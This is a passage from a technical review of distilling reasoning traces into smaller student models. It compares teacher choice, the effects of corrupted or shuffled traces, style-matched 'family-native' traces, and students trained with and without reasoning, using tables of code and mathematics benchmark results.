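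The student trained on traces from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.5%, mostly because of formatting. Phi programs competently but often leaves out the tags that mark a block of code, and the scoring software then counts the answer as wrong. The student evidently learned to leave them out too.

More recent work supports the claim that strength is a poor guide, at least among strong teachers. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often did worse than QwQ-32B. R1 was often a poor teacher for a 3B student, and a 4B teacher could be a poor one for a 14B student. Traces from OpenAI's GPT-OSS, a distant model family, often gave worse results. QwQ-32B belongs to the same Qwen family as the OpenThoughts student, so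 familiarity may explain some of its success, but the study found no simple rule based on size or family.

A large difference in strength between teachers still matters. In *TraceForge* (2026), a student that learned from Qwen-Max scored 18 points lower on HumanEval+ and 28 points lower on MBPP+ than one that learned from Fable 5, a stronger model, even though Qwen-Max was far stronger than the student. Part of that gap may come from style, because rewriting the stronger teacher's traces in the style of the student's own model family also helped.

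*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) suggests that a stronger teacher can be the better choice even when its traces are harder to learn from, one reason being that it answers more questions correctly and so supplies more usable training data. The paper recommends first checking that the trained student outperforms the untrained one, then choosing the stronger teacher if the candidates differ substantially. That check would have caught the valley and most of the unsuitable question sources.

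### When the student is very small

The mismatch between teacher and student is clearest in models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, compared long traces with short worked solutions on the same 7,500 mathematics problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ, wrote the long traces. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size that doesn't reason at length, wrote the short solutions. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

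| Qwen2.5 student | Long traces (%) | Short solutions (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |

Llama students showed the same pattern. The 1B and 3B models did better with short solutions, and the 8B and 70B models did better with long traces. Teacher size had a similar but smaller effect. The 0.5B student did better with a 3B teacher than with a 72B one (20.4% against 16.9%), while the 7B student did better with the 72B teacher (48.9% against 42.3%).

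The failures of the smallest students resemble those in the valley. In one example from Li, Yue and colleagues, a student trained on long traces kept repeating its thoughts and never stopped, while one trained on short solutions stopped at a wrong answer. Training on a mixture of one long trace to every four short solutions worked better than training on either alone. The 3B Qwen student trained on the mixture scored 45.9%, and its responses averaged about 1,250 tokens, compared with 3,400 after training on long traces and 580 after training on short solutions.

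Small models may struggle with long traces partly because they know less about the subject. Li, Yue and colleagues found that long traces harmed a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics much less than the general model of the same size. A small model already trained on a lot of code might therefore be harmed less by long coding traces, but they tested only mathematics. Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *MI-Distillation*. They found that long traces change the student's parameters more strongly than short ones, and in a narrower range of directions. However, this effect was stronger in larger students, which long traces harm less, so it can't fully explain why the smallest students struggle.

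The limit of about 3B is not fixed. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) trained a 4B student on long traces from a large teacher. The student scored 88.5% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and beat some 32B models on several benchmarks. Li, Yue and colleagues used 7,500 examples and a simple recipe, so their result may partly reflect how much data and care a small student needs.

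*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes measuring the fit directly instead of guessing it from size. It gives the student the opening part of a correct trace, has the student continue from there several times, and counts how often the student reaches the right answer. For "Backspace", a student might succeed after reading the first half of R1's trace, in which R1 tries and rejects a comparison from the start of the string, or only after reading the line where R1 switches to comparing from the end. A student that fails even when given most of the trace probably can't use the reasoning, even though the trace is correct.

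## Which features of a trace the student learns from

Two traces for "Backspace" can lead to the same program through very different text. They can differ in correctness, which is whether each step is true. A trace might include the false statement that "ababa" cannot become "ba" and still end in a working program. The two traces can also differ in structure, which is the order of planning, trying an idea, checking it and changing approach, and in closeness, which is how similar the wording is to what the student would write.

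A developer can measure closeness before training as the average log-probability that the student gives to the tokens of the trace:

$$\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

The average log-probability the student assigns to a trace's tokens measures how familiar the text is to the student, and values nearer zero mean more familiar text. This is the average training loss on the trace with the sign flipped, so the loss at the very start of training gives a quick estimate. Correctness and structure have no such formula, and researchers usually study them by damaging good traces and measuring how much worse the student performs.

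### Damaging the steps and damaging their order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 R1 traces for mathematics and programming problems. The model's score rose from 48.9% to 57.0% on LiveCodeBench and from 16.7% to 56.7% on the 2024 AIME. A method that changes fewer than 5% of the parameters worked about as well. They took this as a sign that the student was learning how to organise its reasoning more than it was learning new knowledge.

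The experiments with damaged traces used only mathematics problems. The training set was 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, and a fresh copy of the same 32B student was trained on each altered version. For the changes to structure, another model split each trace into steps wherever the reasoning backtracked, checked itself or changed course. The steps were then shuffled, deleted or replaced with steps from other traces. The written solution after the trace was left unchanged.

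| Training traces | Average over four mathematics benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 56.7 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
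| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

Shuffling the traces removed the whole benefit of training, while wrong answers and missing keywords lowered scores by about 3 points. Students trained on shuffled or shortened traces copied the wording of the reasoning but did not get better at solving problems. The student trained on fully shuffled traces began more than 92% of its responses with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. The student trained on traces with two-thirds of their steps deleted used such words 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but it scored 3 points lower than the untrained model.

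Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. The digit results suggest a narrower conclusion, that SFT tolerates random errors as long as enough of the original signal survives for the correct digit to remain the most likely. When 70% of the digits are random, the original digit still appears about 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the rest by chance), while any particular wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A student that learns these odds still gives the correct digit the highest probability. Once every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the student's arithmetic collapses. This explanation is slightly simplified, because the digits earlier in the trace are altered too.

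The wrong-answer result is also less precise than it looks, because three of the AIME's 30 problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost. The evidence that shuffling hurts is stronger, since scores fell on all four benchmarks and the student solved 37 fewer problems on MATH-500 alone.

Nobody trained or tested these altered-trace students on code. The wrong-answer result is consistent with the filtering experiments on contest problems, where students trained on failed programs did about as well as students trained on working ones. The shuffling result has no such support, but it is plausible, because in a shuffled trace for "Backspace" the decision to compare from the end could come before the failed attempt that justifies it.

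### When wrong steps do harm

A trace that ends in a wrong answer can still consist mostly of good steps. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read a small sample of traces by hand. Four of ten Gemma-2-27B-IT traces that reached the right answer had badly flawed reasoning, while six of ten that reached a wrong answer had only minor problems.

One of their examples asks how many four-course programmes include English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The correct count is 9. One trace reached 9 by coincidence, because it counted each programme with both mathematics courses three times and left out the rest. Another trace split the problem into the correct three cases but miscounted two of them and got 15. A filter on final answers would keep the first trace and discard the second, although the second has the better plan.

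To see what happens when the steps themselves are bad, Chandra and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27B-IT to write solutions full of invented formulas. In one, a problem about lemons and lemonade, the solution multiplies the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24 for no reason. They mixed these with correct solutions in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B, a student with 2 billion parameters:

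| Share of fully flawed solutions | MATH-500 (%) | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 18 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 12 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 8 | 0.59 |
| Human-written solutions, all correct | 17 | 0.86 |

Across the first five rows, the starting loss hardly changes, so closeness is about the same, but the score falls by almost two-thirds. Correctness therefore matters a good deal when errors are pervasive. At 100%, the student scored below the untrained model's 12%.

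Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, found a similar decline with subtler errors. They trained a 1-billion-parameter student, OLMo-2-1B, on GSM8K problems. For each training set, they inserted one type of mistake, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a step, into the first or last equation and recalculated everything after it to be consistent with the mistake. In some sets they corrupted only the trace or only the final answer. As the share of corrupted examples rose to 100%, the average pass@2 fell from 43.6% to 13.8%.

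The student in this experiment is much smaller than the 32B model in Li, Cao and colleagues' study, which may explain part of the difference, but the kind of error may explain more. Errors from random digits cancel out, but if every trace contains the same type of mistake, the student can learn an incorrect rule from them.

Misra and colleagues then continued training with reinforcement learning on uncorrupted problems. Every starting point reached about 60%, and nearly all of the damage disappeared. Starting from SFT on just eight three-line traces of false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, led to a higher score than starting from SFT on the full set of correct solutions (69.3% against 60.7%). Reinforcement learning without SFT reached only 35.0%. They conclude that SFT mainly teaches the form of a trace and reinforcement learning supplies the reasoning. For a student trained only with SFT,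 though, the relevant result is the drop to 13.8%. All of these results are on grade-school arithmetic.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models from scratch on problems with a formal solver. Models trained on traces unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct traces. This is harder to reconcile with the other findings, including the 32B experiment, where unrelated steps did severe harm. The lack of existing reasoning habits to disrupt in a model trained from scratch may partly explain the difference. Such a model is also very different from a fine-tuned code model.

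### Wording closer to the student's own

Chandra and colleagues ran their main test of closeness on mathematics and repeated it on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. They kept 200 tasks for testing and built training sets of 354 examples from the rest. One set used the human-written programs that come with MBPP. Another used versions of those programs that Gemma-2-27B-IT had rewritten in its own style, instructed to preserve the logic exactly. Two more used programs that Gemma wrote from the task descriptions, one with programs that passed all the tests and the other with programs that failed at least one.

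| Student | Human-written (%) | Human-written, rewritten by Gemma (%) | Written by Gemma, correct (%) | Written by Gemma, incorrect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 45 | 49 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 46 | 47 | 45 |

For all three students, incorrect programs in Gemma's wording were better training data than correct programs in a human's wording. Chandra and colleagues call the training texts reasoning traces, but the prompt for MBPP asked for Python code only, with no comments or explanations. The students were learning from programs, so the experiment shows that the wording of an answer can matter, but not how the wording of a trace affects a code model.

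Some of the gaps are small, and one point is only two tasks. Each figure is also the student's best test score from any stage of training, which inflates them all. The gain of 17 to 19 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B is much too large to be chance, but it may have causes other than closeness, because a strong model's rewrite also tidies a program's layout and naming. On the mathematics problems, rewriting lowered the student's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts the text) only from 4.00 to 3.87, yet the score rose from 17% to 20%. Either a small gain in closeness has a large effect, or rewriting helps in some other way. Every student also scored 2 to 6 points higher when trained on Gemma's correct programs than on its incorrect ones, though about 100 of the 354 came from different problems.

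The training text closest to a student's own wording is text it wrote itself. The best evidence that training on such text helps with code is *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), in which Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from 42.4% to 55.3% on a recent version of LiveCodeBench after training on its own unchecked solutions. In theory, a model learns nothing on average from unfiltered samples of its normal output, so the gain probably comes from the sampling settings, which made unlikely tokens rarer in the training text than in the model's usual output. If so, the student became more consistent at what it could already do.

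Traces in the student's own wording can also preserve its mistakes. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own correct traces for questions that require combining facts from several documents, and it scored 42.6% on their main benchmark. They then had a stronger model revise the student's drafts against the documents, and kept whichever version best helped an untrained copy of the student reach the answer. Training on the selected traces gave 58.4%. The second recipe also put extra weight on the answer tokens, so the gain can't all be credited to editing, but training on traces in the student's own wording was clearly not enough by itself.

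The few words where a trace changes direction may matter more than the style of the whole trace. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) had a teacher write several corrections of a student's failed attempt at a mathematics problem. From the corrections that reached the right answer, they chose the one whose first eight sentences after the student's mistake had the highest average log-probability under the student. Later sentences tend to be easy to predict once the reasoning is correct again, so including them would make the corrections harder to tell apart. Students with 7 and 8 billion parameters trained this way had the highest average scores of the methods compared. For "Backspace", the equivalent would be to judge a trace by the lines where it switches from the start of the strings to the end.

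*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on a model's own traces with training on R1's, using a method that teaches reasoning models to write less. The student scored 50.0% and 53.3% on two mathematics contests after training on its own traces, and 43.3% and 26.7% after training on R1's. Each contest has 30 problems, so the gaps are two problems and eight. Both kinds of trace lowered the model's score on the first contest from 73.3%, so this is weak evidence that self-written traces teach anything. It fits better with the idea that unfamiliar traces do more damage.

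### Rewriting a strong teacher's traces

*TraceForge* is the most direct test on code of how a trace's closeness to the student affects learning, because it changes the traces and keeps the answers the same. Its author, Yan Wang, proposes generated reasoning as a substitute for the traces that some providers hide. A model from the student's own family reads the problem and the teacher's answer, then writes several candidate traces that lead to that answer. A second model, trained to recognise the family's genuine traces, picks the most convincing candidate. Wang calls the resulting traces "family-native".

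All the students started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base and trained on 5,000 examples with the same coding prompts:

| Source of the answers | Source of the traces | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| Fable 5 | Family-native | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6.1-SOL | Another synthesis method | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6.1-SOL | Family-native | 59.1 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0 | 24.6 |

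Wang concludes that the family-native trace is "the better teacher", and suspects that students learn more easily from a familiar style. The first two rows are the relevant comparison, since only the trace differs. The gap on HumanEval+ is six problems out of 164, from a single training run of each student. The gap on MBPP+ is 27 tasks out of 378, which is harder to dismiss.

The scores during training give an idea of how much a single run can vary:

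| Training step | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, Fable 5's traces (%) | 52.4 | 66.5 | 61.6 | 33.5 | 64.6 |
| HumanEval+, family-native traces (%) | 58.5 | 56.1 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| MBPP+, Fable 5's traces (%) | 42.9 | 52.1 | 57.4 | 43.7 | 52.4 |
| MBPP+, family-native traces (%) | 53.4 | 56.3 | 59.5 | 58.2 | 59.5 |

The student trained on Fable 5's traces fell from 66% to 34% on HumanEval+, then recovered to 65%. Wang repeated the evaluation at step 1,200 twice and got the same result, so the student itself had temporarily become worse. A developer who stopped at step 600 would have found Fable 5's traces ahead by 10 points. If each student is judged at its best step, the family-native lead shrinks to three problems on HumanEval+ and eight tasks on MBPP+. The MBPP+ lead holds at all five steps, but they come from the same two runs, so they are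 not independent evidence. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much of the lead is real.

Wang also has an interest in the result, since the paper's first page advertises an API that supplies family-native traces. This makes an independent replication desirable, but it is not a reason to reject the numbers, which Wang reports in enough detail to show that they are unstable.

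The table also poses a problem for the style explanation. Qwen3.8-Max belongs to the student's family, so its traces are in the family style, yet the student trained on them did much worse than the one trained on Fable 5's. Wang attributes this to the answers of Qwen3.8-Max, the weaker teacher. But Qwen3.8-Max is still far stronger than a 9B student, and the outputs of the student it taught increasingly fell into loops. With only 5,000 examples, these students may be in or near the valley where training on a few traces leaves a model unable to finish its reasoning. If so, *TraceForge* partly measures which traces disrupt a student's ability to stop. It doesn't report completion rates, which would help show whether this is happening.

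The gap of more than 50 points between the two GPT-6.1-SOL rows is certainly not due to chance, so a bad trace can ruin a student's performance even when it comes with a good answer. Wang says the traces in the worse set used a generic voice, followed numbered steps that the family never writes, and often restated the answer instead of deriving it. These faults are in structure as well as style, and Wang acknowledges that the comparison doesn't separate style from the other differences between the two methods.

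### Why these traces might escape the harm of answer-conditioning

Family-native traces are answer-conditioned, and Lee and colleagues found that such traces can do serious harm. The two results are compatible because most of that harm came from the instruction to reason towards the answer. *TraceForge* gives no such instruction and instead fine-tunes the trace writer on traces that a family model produced before reaching its answer.

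A model trained on such examples learns the distribution $p(r \mid x, y)$, the same one a developer gets by filtering unaided traces for the right answer. Its traces should therefore, in principle, include the false starts and checks of a real search. A model that is only given the answer in its prompt may not follow that distribution.

Two things weaken this argument. First, the trace writer learned from the family's own answers, but *TraceForge* applies it to answers from stronger models. The family might never have reached some of these answers, and for those the trace writer has seen no examples of a genuine search that succeeds. Second, the later training rewards traces for looking genuine, which pulls the trace writer away from the distribution of unaided traces. An independent model rated genuine family traces at 0.66 for authenticity and the selected family-native ones at 0.82, so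 the selected traces probably exaggerate the style.

Lee and colleagues' early-answer measure would be an easy check. Their student trained on answer-conditioned traces stated its answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the student whose training traces came from a model that had not seen the answer, so students do pick up this structure. *TraceForge* does not report this measure for its traces or its students. It also does not compare family-native traces with traces that a family model wrote unaided for the same problems and the same answers. Its result shows at most that an answer-conditioned trace in a familiar style can be better than a stronger model's own trace. An unaided trace in that style might have been better still.

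## Training on the same answers with and without the trace

Every student in *TraceForge* trained on some kind of trace, so Wang's experiments can show which kind is better but not whether a student needs a trace. Testing that requires training another student on the same answers without the trace. Researchers have made this comparison for mathematics and general question answering, but seldom for writing programs.

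### What the two students must share

The two students should start from the same model and train on the same problems and identical final programs. If one student trained on R1's traces and programs and the other on human solutions from a contest archive, their scores would also reflect the difference between human and machine-written code. That difference changed one small student's score by 17 to 19 points in Chandra and colleagues' experiments. Any explanation accompanying the program should appear in both training sets or in neither.

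Using identical training settings for both students can be unfair, because removing the traces also shrinks the dataset. Many developers pack several examples into one long sequence to save computation, and the student's parameters change once per batch of sequences. An example with a 500-token problem, a 6,000-token trace and a 200-token program fills 6,700 tokens with the trace and 700 without it. On a dataset of such examples, the answer-only student would get about a tenth as many updates over the same number of passes and might be undertrained. Searching for good settings separately for each student is fairer, with equal effort and on problems outside the test set. Each training run also needs repeating with several random seeds, since one of Wang's students lost half its HumanEval+ score partway through a single run and then recovered.

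### Better training or more computation

The student trained on traces also writes a trace when tested, so it might use 6,000 tokens on a problem where the answer-only student uses 200. Even if the two students are perfectly matched otherwise, part of its lead may come from that extra computation.

Researchers can separate the two effects by testing both students twice, once with thinking (writing out reasoning before the program) and once without. They can turn thinking off by starting the response with an empty reasoning block, and turn it on for an answer-only student by asking it to reason step by step first. The scores might look like this (the numbers are made up):

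| | Tested without thinking (%) | Tested with thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only training | 30 | 32 |
| Training on traces | 33 | 50 |

Let $S_{ab}$ be a student's score, where $a$ is 1 if it trained on traces and $b$ is 1 if it thinks during the test. The lead of the trace-trained student splits into three parts:

$$S_{11} - S_{00} = \underbrace{(S_{10} - S_{00})}_{\text{training alone}} + \underbrace{(S_{01} - S_{00})}_{\text{thinking alone}} + \underbrace{(S_{11} - S_{10} - S_{01} + S_{00})}_{\text{both together}}$$

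In the example, 3 points of the 20-point lead come from training alone, 2 come from thinking alone, and 15 appear only when the student has both learned to reason and has room to do it. If training alone supplied most of the lead, a developer could train on traces and then run the student without them, as Hsieh and colleagues did with their rationales. If most of the lead requires both training and thinking, every answer will use thousands of tokens.

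A weakness of the no-thinking test is that a student trained to always write a trace first may score low because the format is unfamiliar.

A different control gives both students the same number of tokens. The 6,200 tokens of one trace and program are enough for 31 programs without reasoning, so an answer-only student could write 31 programs and submit one that passes the examples printed in the problem. If it had a 5% chance of solving a hard problem on each independent attempt, at least one of the 31 programs would be right about 80% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because example tests let some wrong programs through, and a student that never tries comparing the "Backspace" strings from the end will fail the same way all 31 times. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a control of this kind for agents that call software tools, with two baselines that use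 as many tokens per task as the method under test.

Published studies fill the four cells of the table unevenly:

- **Opposite corners.** Ren and colleagues compared students trained with and without the thinking, but the matched training sets were mathematical.
- **Thinking on and off in one trained model.** Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, did this for code with a model that was already able to reason.
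- **Thinking without trace training.** Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, asked small code models to reason through the prompt alone.

Most other work on code compares only a trace-trained student that thinks with the same model before training. Wang did test the five *TraceForge* students with thinking disabled, on three multiple-choice benchmarks, and their scores on each were within 1.6 points of one another. This suggests that the choice of training trace matters little when the student can't write a trace itself, but the questions tested general knowledge, and none of the students was trained on answers alone.

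### Students trained to reason about code

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CodeReasoner*, removed the reasoning from a model that predicts what short Python programs do. The model receives a program and an input and predicts the output, or receives the output and finds an input that would produce it. QwQ-32B wrote the traces. The student, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, trained on 17,332 examples by SFT and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Tang and colleagues tested five versions on eight tasks, three of which appear here:

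| Version | Average, eight tasks (%) | Predict the output (%) | Find an input (%) | Predict the next line to run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.0 | 61.0 | 66.0 | 49.7 |
| SFT on traces only | 61.0 | 75.1 | 45.6 | 47.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 60.0 | 65.5 | 68.0 | 52.3 |
| Both stages | 77.1 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 51.4 |
| Direct answer, no reasoning | 48.9 | 53.8 | 54.5 | 47.7 |

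The direct-answer version did worse than the version with no SFT on traces, and even worse than the untrained model. Tang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning chains are critical to the gains, but they don't say whether they retrained this version on answers alone or told the finished model to skip its reasoning. If they retrained it, the result suggests that answer-only training did harm; otherwise, it shows how much the finished model depends on computation at test time. The untrained model also seems to have written out some working before it answered, so it may have used more computation than the direct-answer version.

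The scores by task fit the computation explanation. The full method led the direct version by 32 points on predicting a program's output, which requires following the program from start to finish, but by only 4 points on predicting the next line. A model writing a contest solution doesn't have to work through the program's steps, because the computer runs them. The gap in *CodeReasoner* therefore probably overstates what a student that writes programs would lose without the trace.

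SFT on traces raised the average by only 2 points, and the score for finding inputs fell by 20. The student often wrote very long or repetitive reasoning. About 35% of its responses hit the 4,096-token limit when reinforcement learning began, but only 5% did by the end. A comparison made after SFT alone would have shown little benefit from traces, mostly because the student had not yet learned to stop reasoning.

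*An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports results only for students that write an explanation before the answer, with no answer-only student for comparison. The study trained them to list which functions call which when a program runs. GPT-5.4 wrote a short explanation of the correct list for each of 8,454 programs. Training raised the F1 score (which balances missed calls against false ones) of a 1.5B student from 9.5% to 65.1%, and that of a 32B student from 46.6% to 71.2%. As evidence that explanations help more than answer-only training, the paper cites older studies, including Hsieh and colleagues', that did not test code.

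The omission matters because a student trained only on answers might have made much of the same gain. From their analysis of the errors, they suggest that small models gained the most because the training data taught them conventions, such as how to label a call that creates an object, and answers alone also teach conventions.

### Students trained to write programs

Jalilifard, Rocha and Raimundo (2025), in *Reasoning Distillation and Structural Alignment for Improved Code Generation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 18,360 tasks from TACO. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a correct solution to each problem, and it wrote an explanation of the question's intention, the steps of the algorithm, any formulas and the edge cases. They instructed it not to reveal the code.

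| Version | MBPP+ (%) | MBPP (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 37.7 | 22.0 |
| Trained on explanations and programs | 56.3 | 42.9 | 28.8 |
| The same, with an extra loss on the program | 56.9 | 42.4 | 35.9 |

The explanations came with 18,360 working programs, so the gains of 5 to 8 points could have come from the explanations or the programs. The extra loss rewards a program for resembling the correct one, as measured by a separate model's embeddings. It added 7 points on HumanEval with the explanations unchanged, but barely changed scores on the other two benchmarks.

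Jalilifard and colleagues also put explanations by the 70B model into the untrained 8B model's prompt, which raised its MBPP score from 37.7% to 64.7%. Training the 8B model to write such explanations itself gave only 42.9%. The small model could follow a good plan but rarely produced one. If the 70B model had again seen the correct solutions, hints in its explanations may account for some of the 27-point rise.

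They also checked whether better explanations go with better programs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote explanations for 100 MBPP questions, and Code Llama 7B wrote programs from them. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored each explanation and each program out of 10. The correlation between the two scores was 0.65 for GPT-4 and 0.60 for Claude, but only about 0.3 for scores between 4 and 7. This is weak evidence that the quality of an explanation matters, because neither score came from running the code, and an easy question tends to get a good explanation and a good program whether or not the explanation helped.

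Few studies make matched comparisons on program writing. The closest is Li and Mooney's test of GPT-3.5 with and without editorials, which are short explanations rather than long reasoning traces. The editorial arm solved only a handful more problems. In that arm, a copy of GPT-3.5 that had not been fine-tuned wrote the programs from the editorials, so the two arms differ in more than the training text.

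Wang reports that training on synthetic traces from an earlier method, Trace Inversion, beat training on answers alone. The results on code were weaker, which the method's developers linked to mismatched style and format. *SEER* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave only limited gains on complex programming tasks, but SFT was a baseline for the paper's new method, and researchers usually tune baselines less carefully than their own methods.

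### Asking for reasoning in the prompt

Ghoshal and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to reason. They compared results on HumanEval problems with and without the added comment "Think step by step before implementing". A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also learned to follow requests.

| Model | Plain prompt (%) | With the request to reason (%) |
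|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, base | 9.8 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, base | 17.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, base | 15.9 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 64.6 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, base | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, instruction-tuned | 67.7 | 65.9 |
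| CodeLlama 7B, base | 31.1 | 24.4 |

The same request raised the score of the smallest Qwen base model and lowered that of its instruction-tuned version, while DeepSeek's two models barely changed. On 381 recent LiveCodeBench problems, the Qwen base model rose from 2.4% to 5.8%, and the instruction-tuned one fell from 14.4% to 11.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. The two Qwen versions differed in prompt format as well as instruction tuning, although Ghoshal and colleagues describe instruction tuning as the only difference. The tuned models received the problem in a chat format, while the base models received it as plain text.

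Each response could have at most 512 tokens. When asked to reason, the small instruction-tuned Qwen model left 9.1% of its responses unfinished, up from 1.2%, and all the unfinished responses failed. They account for about a third of the 15-point loss. The rest came from finished programs, whose pass rate fell from 67% to 52%.

A limit of 512 tokens leaves no room for the long traces that students learn from, so we can learn little about trace training from these results. They are relevant to the effect of thinking alone, $S_{01} - S_{00}$. Instruction-tuned models that never learned to write long traces gained at most 2.4 points when asked to reason. The effect varied so much between models that a researcher comparing two students should test each one with and without "think step by step" rather than assume the phrase is neutral.

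A capable model prompted to reason briefly may keep most of the accuracy it gets from long reasoning. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) found that prompts asking for a structured plan reached 85% to 95% of the accuracy of long reasoning with about 10% of the tokens.

### Turning the thinking off in a reasoning model

Qwen3-32B has an official switch that turns thinking on or off without changing the model's parameters. Huang and colleagues used it to compare the two modes over five runs. Two of their benchmarks, HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, pair each original problem with a harder one whose solution must call the solution to the first. In the third, BugsInPy, the model must repair real bugs in Python projects.

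| Benchmark | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) | Runs with a significant gain | Typical thinking tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 71.1 | 76.5 | 2 of 5 | 3,318 |
| MBPP Pro | 68.1 | 69.5 | 0 of 5 | 2,221 |
| BugsInPy | 3.5 | 7.9 | 4 of 5 | 3,469 |

Thinking used roughly 61,000 tokens for each extra HumanEval Pro problem solved and 159,000 for each extra MBPP Pro problem. These estimates use median trace lengths, and long traces probably make the true averages higher. On one HumanEval Pro problem, which asks for the two closest numbers in a list, the model wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning, including the complete function, before giving a 12-line solution.

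Thinking added between 1 and 5 points on these short tasks for a model that had already learned to reason. The experiment can't show how Qwen3-32B would have done without training on traces, because both modes use the same parameters. Huang and colleagues also tested two of DeepSeek's students, but only with thinking on, because those models have no switch to turn it off. The 70B student scored 65.7% on MBPP Pro, below Qwen3-32B with thinking off. The models differ in too many ways for this to count as evidence against traces, but it does show that a long trace doesn't guarantee a better program.

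Huang and colleagues then cut stored traces to their first half and had Qwen3-32B write the program from what remained, with thinking off. The shortened traces scored lower in seven of the eight combinations of four models and two programming benchmarks, by about 1.4 points on average, but no loss was statistically significant. The test was also undemanding, since cutting the trace could hardly lower Qwen3-32B's score on MBPP Pro by more than 2 points. The model solved 68.1% of the problems with no trace and 70.1% with its own full trace.

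### Easy problems and hard problems

The evidence that traces help on easy problems is weak. Thinking made no reliable difference on MBPP Pro, and asking the 7B and 14B instruction-tuned Qwen models to reason hardly changed their HumanEval scores. If a model already gives a high probability to a correct short program, a trace can improve it little, and its score can drop if it runs out of tokens.

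The benefit seems to grow with difficulty. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) provides the clearest contrast in written code. Its model turns word problems into code for an optimisation solver and learns from whether the solver reaches the right result. A version that wrote code directly, without reasoning first, did much worse on most benchmarks, especially on industrial problems and a set of complex ones, but slightly better on a set of easy ones. The reasoning did not come from a teacher, and the direct version skipped it in both training and testing, so this result combines all three parts of the gain. In mathematics, Ren and colleagues did use a teacher's traces. A 14B student trained on them led its answer-only counterpart by 13 points on MATH-500 and by 49 on the harder AIME 2024.

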